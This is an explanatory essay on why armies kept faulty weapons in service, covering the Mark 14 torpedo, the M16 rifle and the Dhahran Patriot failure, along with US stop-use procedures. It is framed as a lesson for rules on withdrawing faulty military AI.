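# Why militaries kept known-defective weapons in service, and what this implies for rules on stopping faulty military AI

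## What it means to keep a faulty weapon in service

Armed forces have often kept using a weapon after their own users, testers or engineers showed that it did not work properly. Historians and official investigators have tried to explain why. Their explanations are now useful because armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence and will need rules for withdrawing AI systems that turn out to be faulty.

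Three American cases show the pattern. In the first two years of the Pacific war, US submarines attacked with the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran too deep, exploded too early, or hit the target and did not explode. In Vietnam, soldiers and Marines carried M16 rifles that jammed in combat, and enough of them wrote home about it that Congress opened an inquiry in 1967. In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the Army had received data pointing to the software fault two weeks before the attack.

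### From the design office to the troops, and back

A weapon begins in a design office, the part of a military that develops, approves and answers for it. For American torpedoes this was the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, working through its torpedo station at Newport. The design then goes to a factory, and the handover can go badly. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history of the Second World War, reports that when a new plant in Illinois began to make a destroyer torpedo that Newport knew how to build, much of the know-how existed only in people's memories or in "some foreman's little black book". Finally, the weapon reaches the operating forces, the units and commanders who use it and who depend on what the design office tells them. Each torpedo reached the fleet with a log of its test runs, and the torpedo officer on board used that log to work out the settings.

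The chain can be much longer. When the Army investigated the M16, its review panel had to search the files of several major commands, three arsenals, a ballistics laboratory, the infantry's school and test board, and contractors including Colt and Remington. The search produced more than 3,500 documents, according to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968). With that many offices involved, it is not obvious which should hear about a jammed rifle or which has to act.

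The U.S. Army now transfers equipment from developers to troops through a formal decision called materiel release, which certifies that a system is safe, suitable and supportable. An earlier Army regulation also allowed conditional release, which lets troops have equipment before it has met every requirement. The Army's *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* announces a newer policy that gives the decision to Portfolio Acquisition Executives, the officials accountable for delivering the equipment. The policy is meant to speed up delivery, but it also means that the person who certifies a system has a stake in its arriving on time.

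Complaints have to travel the same route in the opposite direction, officially as product quality deficiency reports. The Defense Logistics Agency's *DLM 4000.25, Volume 2* (2025) requires units to send the most urgent class of report within 24 hours of discovering a defect and the next class within three calendar days. Units must report a defective item even if they can still use it, and they should coordinate with the office responsible for the item before contacting the manufacturer.

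Users who think the official route has failed look for another. Soldiers with faulty M-16s wrote to their parents, the parents forwarded the letters to their congressmen, and the House Armed Services Committee formed an investigating subcommittee, as the journalist James Fallows recounts in an essay carried by the history site Bunk. The committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* came out in October 1967.

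### Three senses of "known"

Saying that a military "knew" about a defect can mean that users had reported it, that a test had confirmed it, or that the responsible office had accepted it, by telling the forces officially or by starting a repair. A fault can remain at the first stage for years, so a critic who writes that "they knew" may be describing a time when the people with the power to act sincerely believed nothing was wrong.

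Crew reports alone are weak evidence of a defect, which is why the stages are separate. A crew can mishandle a good weapon, and a submarine captain sees a miss whether the cause was a misjudged ship's speed or a torpedo that ran under the keel. The design office therefore has a fair reason to ask for more than complaints, but it can also use that reason as an excuse not to act.

The time between stages varies greatly from case to case. A destroyer command reported deep-running torpedoes in 1938, after many came up with mud on their noses. The fleet confirmed the fault in the submarines' Mark 14 only in the summer of 1942, by firing it through nets, and on August 1 the services received official notice that it ran ten feet too deep. The long delay was between report and confirmation, and official acceptance of the fault followed quickly.

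*This Day In History* reports that a congressman read a Marine's letter about jammed M16 rifles to the House on May 23, 1967, and that the Defense Department acknowledged a "serious increase" in malfunctions about three months later, on August 28. Troops had been complaining before he read the letter.

In the Dhahran case, all three stages took five days. The Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data on February 11, confirmed a loss of accuracy, and released corrected software on February 16. But the software did not reach Dhahran until February 26, the day after the attack. In between, users got only a message that warned of "very long run times" and gave no number of hours. An office can accept that a fault exists while the people operating the weapon still don't know what to do about it.

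### The forms a stop can take

A stop-use order is an instruction to stop using a weapon, wholly or in part, until a stated condition is met. The broadest kind takes a whole fleet out of service. On November 29, 2023, a V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, crashed off Japan. One week later Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), the Navy's design office for aircraft, grounded every variant. According to Seapower's *NAVAIR Statement on V-22 Osprey Grounding* (2023), the command did so because early evidence pointed to a materiel failure, though the underlying cause was still unknown and no defect had been confirmed.

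Other orders are partial stops, such as switching off a faulty feature while leaving the rest of the weapon in service. In July 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commanding the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to disable the magnetic part of the torpedo exploder and rely on contact with the target's hull. NAVAIR similarly restricted two heavy helicopters, the CH-53E and MH-53E, after a mishap. Crews could still fly them, but could not refuel in the air or move fuel between tanks in flight while teams inspected wiring and fuel lines.

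A second method is to limit the conditions of use. In December 2024 the U.S. Navy ordered a check of the flight hours on each Osprey's proprotor gearboxes before its next flight. Aircraft whose gearboxes had passed a set number of hours went back to flying under restrictions from the previous March. Those below the threshold got additional restrictions until their gearboxes were upgraded or reached it. This return-to-service condition was clear because a crew could tell from the logbook which rule applied.

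Replacement is slower and costs more, and the force has to rely on its fallback in the meantime. Late in the Second World War the Bureau of Ordnance found that zinc plating inside some destroyer torpedoes was corroding and clogging the water strainers, and it recalled them for stripping and replating. Destroyers rarely fired torpedoes by then, so they could spare them. A submarine in 1942 could not have spared its torpedoes as easily.

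Some defect notices leave the weapon in use. In January 1942 the Bureau told the fleet that the Mark 10, an older submarine torpedo, ran four feet deeper than set. Crews could correct for an error of known size, so the warning was enough.

### How a service orders a stop today

The U.S. Army's *Army Equipment Safety and Maintenance Notification System* (2009), a regulation revised in 2010, sets out one such procedure in detail. The U.S. Army reissued it in January 2018, so particular offices and deadlines may have changed. It provides for "safety of flight" messages for aircraft and "safety of use" messages for ground equipment, and both come in three categories:

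- An emergency message takes a fleet, or part of one, out of operation at once because a fault could cause a catastrophic accident.
- An operational message limits what the equipment may do.
- A technical message orders an inspection or repair, and can also take equipment out of service until somebody has done the work.

A command that discovers a hazard must immediately telephone the Army's safety center, its materiel command and the program's managers, and must reduce the danger itself while it waits for guidance. Once the program manager or the responsible materiel commander judges the risk to be high, that official has 24 hours to draft an emergency message, or 72 hours to draft any other kind. Coordination among the offices normally takes up to another 72 hours, and dispatch up to 24. If every step uses its full allowance, an emergency message goes out five days after the official judges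 the risk to be high.

The rules on who may decide are stricter than the rules on time. Only the Chief of Staff of the Army or the Vice Chief can authorize an emergency message, or accept a high risk that the message's measures do not reduce and let troops keep operating the equipment. The Army's operations staff briefs them on how a grounding would affect missions. A named person therefore has to choose between a dangerous weapon and no weapon, which was not true at the start of any of the three historical cases.

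Equipment returns to service when units have completed the steps listed in the message. If the message lists none, the equipment stays out of service until the materiel command sends further instructions.

Two large gaps in the system can keep a faulty weapon in service. First, in combat, a major general or above may temporarily set a safety message aside when operations are so urgent that they "override the consequences of continued operation", but must then notify the materiel command. Second, a safety message requires a fault that could injure or kill people or damage equipment. Anything else goes out as a maintenance message, which cannot take equipment out of service. The materiel command's subordinate headquarters choose between the two, and a weapon that merely fails to work could fall into either category. Ammunition has a separate rule, the U.S. Army's *Malfunctions Involving Ammunition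 and Explosives Policy* (2023), under which a malfunction is itself a ground for suspending or restricting the item.

The Navy's system for aircraft gives engineers more weight. Under a NAVAIR (2016) manual, the command's head is the airworthiness authority for the whole department, and a single office below him issues every flight clearance. A U.S. Navy (2005) instruction governs how engineers review a risk and recommend grounding aircraft, preventing missile launches or denying the use of munitions.

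### Three explanations

The first explanation is that design offices defended their own work. The office that had developed and approved the weapon also judged complaints about it, and treated them as attacks or as excuses for bad handling. The historian Clay Blair held this view of the torpedoes, writing that the fleet found and fixed each defect "over the stubborn opposition of the Bureau of Ordnance" (quoted in Zimmerman 2013). Fallows makes a related charge about the M16, that bureaucratic pressures ruined a brilliant design.

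According to the second explanation, poor tests hid the faults. The engineers were sincere, but their trials were so unlike combat that a defective weapon could pass, and the results gave them grounds to doubt the complaints. This is the Bureau of Ordnance's own account. *Torpedoes* denies any "petty attempts to cover past errors" and blames "misplaced confidence" instead. The Bureau had an obvious interest in that version, though the chapter also harshly criticizes the Bureau's testing.

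The third is that a faulty weapon seemed better than none. Commanders knew something was wrong but kept using the weapon because stopping would have left their troops with less. The Army wrote this reasoning into regulation with its combat exception. *Torpedoes*, by the Bureau's historians, similarly argues that even the uncorrected Mark 14 got better results than British or German torpedoes. The GAO found a trace of the same reasoning in the Gulf War, when American commanders declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots for fear of shutting the system down.

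These explanations can all be partly true of the same weapon. Testers at Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets to check their depth, and when the nets showed a different depth from the recording instrument, they discounted the nets. The testing was poor, and the institution also trusted its own equipment over evidence against it.

Each reason for keeping a faulty weapon in service calls for a different remedy. If design offices protect their work, someone outside them should judge complaints and have the power to stop the weapon's use. If the tests were at fault, money should go into trials with real warheads, ordinary crews and realistic targets, because a spare weapon does not help a force that has not yet found out the first one is defective. If commanders had nothing better to use, the force needs to prepare a fallback before the weapon fails, because better tests would do little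 for them.

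## The view that design offices defended their own work

The M16 rifle provides the strongest evidence for this explanation, because a House Armed Services subcommittee, chaired by Representative Richard Ichord, accused the responsible offices in writing during the Vietnam War. In a 1981 essay that draws on the hearing record, Fallows argued that the Army's weapons bureaucracy disliked a rifle it had not designed, altered it for the worse, and then defended the alterations while soldiers died with jammed rifles.

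Although the Army's offices had not invented the M16, they had their own specifications and choice of gunpowder to defend, as well as the older rifle they preferred.

### A rifle from outside

In 1957 General Willard Wyman, head of the Continental Army Command, asked Eugene Stoner of the Armalite company for a light rifle that fired a small, fast bullet. Stoner designed the AR-15, which the Army later renamed the M16. The Army had just adopted the M14, a heavier rifle from its own arsenals. After the Infantry Board tested the AR-15 in 1958, it recommended considering the rifle as a replacement for the M14, but in 1959 the Army's chief of staff decided to keep the M14's larger cartridge. The AR-15 entered American service through the Air Force, where General Curtis LeMay kept requesting it after the Defense Department turned him down.

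In March 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the Army responsible for buying the rifle for all the services. Several offices together acted as the Army's design office, and Fallows calls them "the ordnance corps". The Army Materiel Command was at the top, and Frankford Arsenal handled ammunition. A project manager, Colonel Howard Yount, chaired a technical committee with members from all the services.

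There is good evidence that some of these people were biased against the AR-15. In late 1962 the Army compared the AR-15 with the M14, and the Secretary of the Army had the inspector general investigate the comparison. According to Fallows, the inspector found that it was blatantly rigged, with hand-picked M14s and a planning meeting whose minutes recorded an agreement to report only tests that made the AR-15 look bad. The U.S. Army review panel of 1968 reprinted a milder set of conclusions from the same investigation. These called the tests themselves fair, but also found that the Infantry School and Infantry Board had analyzed and reported them in a way that "tended to favor the M14", and that higher commands had discounted the bias.

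The panel also printed two admissions from inside the Army. In November 1964 the chief of research and development conceded that the "not invented here" attitude was a real problem, though he denied that it explained the Army's position on the rifle. In 1968 the vice chief of staff wrote that the M16's troubles would have been worse under the chief of ordnance, a post abolished in 1962, because of "his traditional bias against any item which was not Ordnance developed".

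Bias in 1962 does not show that the later changes to the rifle were sabotage. The first of the three changes Fallows lists was a handle for pushing a stuck cartridge home. Yount could justify it only "on the basis of direction" from his superiors, and in three years the Air Force had recorded no malfunction that it would have fixed. But Army officers who accompanied the subcommittee to Vietnam noted that soldiers used the handle often enough to justify it. The second change gave the barrel a tighter twist, so that the bullet spun faster. Fallows says this cut the bullet's wounding power by as much as 40 percent to satisfy an Arctic requirement. The tighter twist did solve a problem in extreme cold, though not one that soldiers would face in Vietnam. The Army's ballistics laboratory found that at 65 degrees below zero the bullet's stability factor, which must exceed 1 for steady flight, was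 0.90 with the old twist and 1.20 with the new one. The third change, to the powder, did the most harm.

### How the rifle came to jam

An automatic rifle uses the energy of one shot to prepare the next. In the M16, some of the gas from the burning powder passes through a small port in the barrel and back along a tube, then drives the bolt carrier backward. The bolt, which closes the rear end of the barrel, moves back with the carrier, and a claw called the extractor pulls the empty cartridge case out of the chamber. The carrier then hits a buffer, a spring pushes everything forward again, and the bolt loads a fresh cartridge. The timing of this cycle depends on how fast the powder burns.

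Stoner timed the rifle for IMR 4475, a Du Pont powder made of short, thin, hollow tubes and often called stick powder. In 1964 the Army approved a replacement, WC 846, a ball powder that Olin Mathieson made in small round grains. According to Fallows, more than 90 percent of the cartridges used in Vietnam contained ball powder.

The new powder burned dirtier, and it was still burning when the bullet passed the gas port, so burning powder entered the gas tube and left residue there. It also drove the mechanism harder. Stoner told the subcommittee that the rate of fire rose from about 750 rounds a minute to about 1,000. The U.S. Army panel put it close to 960, against a permitted maximum of 850. At such speeds the bolt carrier bounced as it closed, and the rifle sometimes failed to fire. Stoner added that a bolt that moves too fast pulls harder on the case and starts pulling while gas pressure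 still holds the case against the chamber walls.

The worst malfunction was a spent case stuck in the chamber. The chamber had no chrome lining, and in Vietnam its bare steel rusted and pitted. A brass case swells when the cartridge fires, and it can stick to a rough or dirty chamber wall. The journalist C. J. Chivers, whose account Machine Design excerpts, describes stuck cases that sometimes tore apart, leaving pieces that were hard to remove. A soldier usually had to push a cleaning rod down the barrel to knock the case out, so a missing rod could be fatal.

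Soft brass may have contributed. The U.S. Army's *Ammunition Development Program* (1968) records that the Army set a mandatory hardness for the cases of its larger NATO cartridge but not for the M16's. Frankford Arsenal expected trouble and in October 1964 proposed a way to measure hardness. The project manager saw no need for a rule until 1967, when the Marines reported that cases from Federal Cartridge Company ammunition were sticking. Frankford found that the walls of those cases were softer than in earlier lots. The company could not explain the change but agreed to go back to its old pattern.

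Fallows puts nearly all the blame on the powder, but the panel's data do not support him. Failures to fire rose sharply after the Army approved ball powder, which fits his account. But failures to extract fell then, probably because the bolt was driven harder and had more energy to pull out the case. They rose slightly with the new buffer and fell again once the chamber had a chrome lining. The panel warned that these were not "hard" data, because the tests behind them differed so much. Still, they suggest that corroded chambers did more than powder to cause failures to extract, the jam that soldiers feared most.

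### What the Army knew, and when

The table gives the main dates, most of them from the U.S. Army panel. Colt's 1964 complaint and the two tests at the end of 1965 come from Fallows. The last column shows whether each fault was reported, confirmed or accepted at the time.

| Date | Event | What the Army knew |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 1964 | The Army tests substitute powders and does not measure the rate of fire | Nothing yet |
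| 1964 | The Army approves ball powder. Colt, the manufacturer, warns that rifles firing it will not pass the acceptance test | Fast firing reported |
| September–December 1965 | Colt and then Frankford Arsenal find that ball powder makes the rifle fire faster and malfunction more | Fast firing confirmed |
| December 1965 | The Army approves M16s for combat battalions in Vietnam | Fast firing confirmed, with no repair |
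| January 1966 | The technical committee sends Colt's new buffer for testing. A logistics command in Vietnam reports stuck cases | Stuck cases reported |
| July 1966 | The project manager approves the new buffer | Fast firing accepted |
| October–December 1966 | A technical team goes to Vietnam and verifies the malfunctions | Stuck cases confirmed |
| November 7, 1966 | The chief of staff directs the Army to adopt the M16 as its standard rifle | Same as above |
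| December 1966 | Factories begin delivering rifles with the new buffer | Repair of fast firing begins |
| April–May 1967 | Another team finds pitted chambers. Colt proposes chrome plating on April 12, and the Army approves it on May 26 | Corrosion confirmed and accepted |
| May 3–August 22, 1967 | The Ichord subcommittee is formed and holds its hearings | Public controversy |
| September 1967 | Rifles with chromed chambers enter service | Repair of corrosion begins |

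On May 23, during the hearings, a congressman read the House a letter from a Marine. According to RallyPoint's *23 may this day in us military history*, the Marine wrote that almost all the Americans killed in the battle for Hill 881 had died because their new rifles jammed. Nobody could have verified such an extreme claim, but by then the Army had known for well over a year from its own tests that the rifle malfunctioned more with the powder it was supplying.

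The way the Army accepted rifles from the factory is the hardest fact to excuse. Colt had told the technical committee that it could not guarantee its rifles when fired with ball powder, because six in ten exceeded the permitted rate of fire. The committee let Colt test with whatever ammunition it had in stock. Colt used stick powder, its rifles passed, and the Army sent them to war with ball powder. Fallows counts at least 330,000 rifles delivered on these terms. The U.S. Army panel does not dispute this. In explaining why Colt's malfunction figures stayed so steady, it mentions that Colt's tests used only stick powder until the new buffer arrived.

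The subcommittee concluded that the project manager, members of the committee and others up to an assistant secretary of defense had "knowingly accepted M-16 rifles that would not pass the approved acceptance test". It also said that the "failure on the part of officials with authority in the Army" to get the defects of the 5.56mm ammunition corrected, which they had been told about, "borders on criminal negligence". It did not say that anyone had set out to ruin the rifle. The subcommittee criticized one general who had approved purchases from Colt and then joined its parent company, but it found no real evidence of corruption.

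### "Clean your rifle"

From the beginning, the Army usually answered complaints by saying that soldiers were not cleaning their rifles. In January 1966 the logistics command in Vietnam reported that cartridge cases were sticking in the chamber and blamed lack of cleaning, according to the U.S. Army. The technical team that arrived in October 1966 blamed poor cleaning, wrong lubrication and worn parts, and spent its time teaching maintenance. According to Defense Media Network, the early Army surveys centered on maintenance, and no report exists from the second one, in January and February 1967. Fallows points out that as late as 1971, an M16 project manager writing a history of the rifle blamed maintenance for its bad press and did not mention the powder.

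The soldiers' letters describe men who wanted to clean their rifles and could not. On December 24, 1966, a soldier wrote to the makers of a rifle lubricant that he had checked the weapons of friends killed in recent fights and found a round stuck in the chamber of nearly 70 percent of them. He offered to pay for 360 cans himself, enough for his whole company. A Marine asked his parents for a cleaning rod and a paintbrush. Subcommittee investigators confirmed that another Marine, who had the only cleaning rod in his squad, died while running along the line to clear other men's rifles. The Army had told soldiers in leaflets that the M16 "will fire longer without cleaning or oiling than any other known rifle".

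The Army had some evidence for this. Its review panel questioned more than 2,000 men in Vietnam in early 1968 and found that about 23 percent were oiling their ammunition, which every directive forbade. The 1966 team found men loading 21 rounds into magazines made for 20. The panel concluded that poor training and missing cleaning materials had contributed heavily to the malfunctions of late 1966 and early 1967. But the Army was responsible for both. About 28 percent of the men questioned had received no M16 training after reaching Vietnam, and 24 percent had received none before. The command that shipped the rifles had interpreted a regulation to mean that it did not have to pack the manuals with them.

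It is difficult to disprove in the field that poor cleaning caused a rifle to jam. An inspector who opens a jammed rifle in a jungle will nearly always find dirt in it, and cannot see how the powder burned. Controlled tests can separate the two causes, and the Army had results from some by December 1965. Colt and Frankford Arsenal had fired both powders in the same kinds of rifle, and ball powder produced far more malfunctions, about six times as many in Frankford's test. Soldiers' cleaning could not explain that difference. The people teaching cleaning in Vietnam ten months later either did not have these results or did not think they mattered.

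The optimism also reached senior officials. On May 15, 1967, Robert Brooks, an assistant secretary of the Army, told the subcommittee that the team sent the previous fall seemed to have solved the problem, since no further reports of jamming had come through Army channels. That same week, another technical team in Vietnam was finding pitted chambers and estimated that about one rifle in ten would need a new barrel every three months.

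The panel eventually moved away from blaming soldiers. It found that men cleaned their rifles almost daily, yet cartridge cases still stuck often enough to damage their confidence. It said that improving the rifle deserved as much emphasis as better care by the rifleman, which earlier surveys had stressed.

### Why the Army changed the powder

Fallows treats the decision to change powders as the center of the case and the hardest to explain innocently. The Army required the bullet to leave the muzzle at 3,250 feet per second, give or take 40, while pressure in the chamber stayed below 52,000 pounds per square inch. Fallows argues that the velocity figure did not come from any of the rifle's designers or users. The rifle had performed very well with a bullet about 100 feet per second slower. The Army's requirement was one the rifle had never met, so it was certain to rule out the original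 powder.

The U.S. Army panel traces the figures to the commercial specifications for the cartridge. They were already in the technical documents that the Army and Air Force drew up jointly in 1962 and early 1963, which called for the original powder. Remington, which made the early ammunition, had vouched for them. When the Army wanted ammunition in bulk, Du Pont reported for the first time that its powder could not meet the velocity and pressure limits together. At the end of January 1964 the project manager was having trouble getting acceptable bids for even the first million of the 150 million rounds the Army needed that year. Du Pont's difficulty was real, since the first nineteen lots of a later stick powder from the company, which the ammunition plants began loading in late 1966, also did poorly against the limits before the twentieth met them.

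So the Army had a practical reason to look for another powder, but it also had other options. It acknowledged in a written statement to the subcommittee that it could have lowered the required velocity. It said this would have somewhat reduced the rifle's range and effectiveness, but that it would probably have made that choice had it foreseen how ball powder would behave. A more streamlined bullet might also have helped. In June 1963 Frankford Arsenal reported that such a bullet could leave the muzzle 50 feet per second slower and still be moving faster than the existing one at 100 yards and beyond. The lower muzzle velocity would have eased the pressure problem, but the change would have required new barrels and new ammunition stocks, and the ballistics laboratory expected little gain in lethality. The project manager canceled further work in April 1964.

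The panel itself severely criticized the Army on this point. It found that the availability of powder and the preferences of cartridge makers had influenced the Army's decisions, and that the Army had accepted powders that were not the best for the rifle. The test that approved ball powder had left out the rate of fire. In December 1966 the head of the Army Materiel Command told the project manager to "come to grips at an early date" with the velocity requirement, but the project manager had not done so by June 1968.

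The subcommittee strongly suggested going back to the original powder. That had become harder by the time it reported, because the Army had adjusted the rifle to the ball powder it had chosen, using a new buffer to slow a mechanism that the powder had sped up. The Army could no longer change the rifle or the powder separately. In January 1968 a test in Panama found that the later stick powder contributed to malfunctions in the rifle, and the Defense Department suspended its use in ordinary cartridges.

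### Organizations with conflicting aims

Arthur Squires, a chemical engineer, summarizes the argument of Thomas McNaugher's 1984 study *The M-16 Controversies* in a 1986 book chapter, *The AR-15 … the M-16*. He accepts the criminal negligence finding as a fair way to remember the affair but, following McNaugher, says that dislike of the rifle played only a minor part in what Yount's committee did. He writes that the committee "performed honorably" under constraints it had not chosen.

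Two of those constraints conflicted. McNamara believed that the AR-15 was ready for large-scale manufacture and needed no more testing or development, but the Infantry Board had required a bullet that could pierce a helmet at 500 meters. The rifle was ready only if somebody relaxed the helmet requirement, and McNaugher shows that the committee could not do so. On this reading, the Army as a whole could have lowered the velocity, but the officers choosing the powder could not.

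Conflict between the services caused further delay. In 1963 they spent months arguing over primers, the small caps that ignite the powder. The M16's firing pin moved freely and could strike the primer when the bolt closed, so the Army staff feared accidental shots. The Air Force opposed Colt's devices for restraining the pin because they might cause misfires. The Army suspended its ammunition purchase until the two sides settled on a lighter pin in December. Meanwhile, nobody was studying how the whole rifle moved as it fired, and the Army did not order that analysis until January 1968.

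The Army also never meant to keep the M16 for long. Between 1962 and 1966, its small-arms research was almost entirely on a futuristic weapon, the Special Purpose Individual Weapon, which it expected to issue in the late 1960s. The M16 was a one-time purchase for special units until the war grew, and by then, according to the U.S. Army panel, the Army had little time to test it. Colt owned the drawings, so changes to the rifle had to start with the company. Test results went to the project manager who had ordered the tests, and often nobody above him knew they had taken place. The panel's appendix on management, the U.S. Army's *Review and Analysis of the Army Organizational Structure and Management Practices* (1968), calls the number of Army bodies involved in rifles "surprisingly large", even after some reform.

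### Denial or disorder

Much of what went wrong with the M16 can be explained without a design office defending its own work. The Army shipped twelve rifles with chromed chambers to Vietnam to learn how they performed. In May 1967 a team sent from the United States could find only two of them, and nobody had collected any data. In the fall of 1966 Washington asked the Army command in Vietnam whether more soldiers needed M16 training before they left home. The command said no, although it was seeing serious malfunctions and blaming some of them on poor training. The new buffer took five months to go from final approval to production, during the war. None of these failures protected anyone's reputation. The Army did not resist every repair, either. It approved the chromed chamber six weeks after Colt proposed it, without waiting for a test of its own.

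The acceptance tests are the best evidence of denial in the case, whatever officials felt about Stoner's rifle. Disorder does not explain them, because the officials who let Colt test with stick powder knew why Colt had asked. According to Fallows, the Army reasoned that since it did not accept the theory that ball powder was the cause, it had no reason to care which powder Colt used. If the Army had sincerely doubted the theory, it could have tested it by insisting on the ammunition the troops would carry. Instead it removed the one routine check that would have kept showing the fault, and it left that arrangement in place after its own arsenal had confirmed the effect in December 1965.

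Because the Army was reviewing itself, the panel's findings against it carry weight, but the fact that the panel didn't address motives carries much less. A recent history reviewed by HistoryNet takes a position between those of Fallows and McNaugher. It says the Defense Department rushed out a rifle that "wasn't yet fit for service", and that many of the flaws corrected in 1967 could have been corrected earlier because others had already identified them.

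One service, the Air Force, objected in time to the change to ball powder, pointing out that its rifles had been extremely reliable with the original ammunition even though that ammunition missed the velocity figure. But McNamara had centralized purchasing for efficiency and the Army now bought for all the services, so the Air Force had to take the new powder even though it was the best-informed critic of the ammunition.

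## The view that poor tests hid the faults

The Army kept sending M16s to Vietnam after its own arsenal had measured the rifle's faults. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, by contrast, entered the Second World War with years of test records that wrongly showed its main submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, running as it should. *Torpedoes*, written by the Bureau's historians, argues that these records explain much of what followed. Engineers who had seen the torpedo pass its trials had reason to doubt captains who reported that it failed. The captains' reports also contradicted one another. Some captains claimed hits with more than 60 percent of their shots, while others using the same equipment in the same waters hit with fewer than 10 percent.

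The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, began designing the Mark 14 torpedo in 1930. It weighed about a ton and a half, carried a quarter ton of explosive and could run 4,500 yards at 46 knots. It had three faults: it ran about ten feet too deep, some torpedoes exploded short of the target (prematures), and some hit the target without exploding (duds).

### Why the torpedo ran deep

A torpedo holds its depth by measuring water pressure, which rises steadily with depth. In the Mark 14, the sea pushed against one side of a diaphragm and a spring pushed against the other. The crew chose a depth by adjusting the spring. When the spring pushed harder than the water, the mechanism turned the rudders to steer the torpedo deeper.

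This works only if the pressure at the sensor matches the pressure of still water at the same depth, and around a fast torpedo it often does not. In a history of American torpedoes for the Naval Submarine League, Frederick Milford explains that moving water raises the pressure at the nose by the equivalent of 39 feet of extra depth at 30 knots, and 88 feet at 45 knots. Farther back, the pressure falls below the still-water value, especially along the tapering tail. The error grows with the square of the speed, so it was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33.

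Older torpedoes had the depth sensor well forward. Newport moved it to the tail, which was closer to the rudders and had more room. There it measured too low a pressure, so the mechanism steered the torpedo down until the reading matched the setting.

The Bureau made the problem worse by enlarging the warhead in stages, from 507 pounds of TNT to 668 pounds of a stronger explosive called Torpex, because each addition made the nose heavier.

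Newport checked depth with a depth and roll recorder, which sat in the head of the test torpedo and also measured pressure. Water flowing past that part of the head lowered the pressure by almost as much as it did at the tail. Suppose the flow reduced both readings by the equivalent of 10 feet of water. A torpedo set for 10 feet would then run at 20, and the recorder would show 10. If an engineer tested the recorder in still water, it would read correctly because no water was flowing past it.

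Newport was checking one pressure gauge with another on the same moving body, so it should have expected the two devices to share some error. Milford notes that the necessary theory of water flow was available in the 1930s, though most design engineers probably did not know it. An article on HistoryNet calls the match between the devices "pure bad luck", and luck does explain why the two errors were nearly the same size.

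Newport's occasional net firings measured depth independently, but the engineers discounted them because a net does not hang straight in even a slight current. A hole measured on land as 20 feet down the net may not have been 20 feet deep in the water. The engineers were right that nets were imprecise, but an imprecise independent check can still reveal an error that a more precise check shares with the weapon being tested.

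### One sinking in 1926

The Mark 14 carried the Mark 6 exploder, which could set off the warhead either on contact with a hull or by sensing a ship's magnetism. The magnetic method appealed to the Bureau because navies had begun to protect the sides of their big ships against torpedoes. An explosion under the ship would avoid that protection and might break the keel.

A steel ship distorts the earth's magnetic field around it. As the torpedo entered the distorted field, the change produced a small voltage in a coil, which vacuum tubes amplified to release the firing pin. Work on this magnetic exploder began at Newport in June 1922 under the code name G-53. On May 8, 1926, a torpedo with the new exploder sank an old submarine that the Navy had towed out to sea. In the remaining years of peace, the Navy never again tested the exploder with a real warhead against a realistic target.

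Accounts differ on how many shots the Navy fired in 1926. According to *Torpedoes*, the first shot sank the hulk. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, which partly defends the Bureau, counts two shots and describes a photograph of one torpedo passing under the hulk without exploding. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews 2011), a Naval Postgraduate School teaching case, also counts two shots and one failure. If that is right, the Bureau relied for fifteen years on a result that is equally likely whether an exploder works nine times in ten or one time in ten.

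Newport kept testing without explosions. Cox (2017), director of the Navy's historical office, reports in the history *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor in these trials. The Navy counted a trial as a success when the torpedo passed under the ship. The trials therefore showed that the torpedo could find its target, but not whether the exploder would go off.

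Most of the testing also took place in one part of the world. The earth's magnetic field is level at the magnetic equator and vertical at the magnetic poles, and near Newport it slopes at about 60 degrees. The Mark 6 responded to changes in the horizontal part of the field. These changes are sharpest, and occur closest to the point directly under the keel, where the earth's field is steep. Nearer the equator, where American submarines were fighting, the signal was weaker and came in the wrong place. A torpedo that ran shallower than the ship's bottom could also enter the ship's magnetic field early and explode some 50 feet from the hull, which looked like a hit through a periscope.

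Design and manufacturing faults made matters worse. The generator that powered the exploder had poorly adjusted brushes, and leaky castings let water into the exploder's compartment.

### A firing pin that stuck on good shots

Contact with a hull was supposed to be the simple way to set off the warhead. The impact dislodged a ring, releasing a spring-driven firing pin that struck a cap and started the explosion. In older exploders the pin moved along the length of the torpedo, so a harder impact made it work better. But in the Mark 6 the pin moved along two guide studs at right angles to the torpedo's path.

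When a Mark 14 hit a ship squarely at 46 knots, the torpedo slowed with a force about 500 times that of gravity. This pressed the firing pin against its guides and produced nearly 190 pounds of friction, which the spring could not reliably overcome. Sometimes the blow also bent the guides. Glancing hits were gentler, so the pin usually worked.

The same mechanism had worked well in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots, but the forces in a square hit almost doubled when the speed rose to 46.3 knots. In the late 1930s, Newport had thrown torpedoes against steel plates and found that the pin struck too weakly. It fixed this with a stronger spring, but later increases in speed cancelled the improvement. According to *Torpedoes*, the Navy did not discover this until the war.

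### How each fault hid the next

In combat, each of the torpedo's three faults hid the next. When a torpedo passed far under a ship, the magnetic exploder had little to respond to, so premature explosions were rare. The torpedo also never touched the hull, so its firing pin was not tested. Early in 1942 the Bureau advised crews to set torpedoes with the magnetic exploder to run ten feet under the keel. Because the torpedoes also ran ten feet deeper than set, which was not yet known, they passed about 20 feet under it. After the fleet corrected the depth in August 1942, more torpedoes entered the ship's magnetic field from the side, and reports of premature explosions increased. When the Pacific Fleet disabled the magnetic feature in the summer of 1943, every shot depended on the firing pin, and the duds became obvious.

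The faults could also cancel out. Some torpedoes that crews had aimed at a ship's side ran under it instead and exploded magnetically. Captains recorded these explosions as successes, and their records did not show that two things had gone wrong.

Masking also made each repair look like a failure. Matthews notes that sinkings did not rise dramatically after the depth correction. Captains who had been promised a fix and still came home without results could reasonably conclude that the Bureau did not understand its own weapon, while Bureau officials who had just fixed a real defect could just as reasonably blame the captains for the remaining misses.

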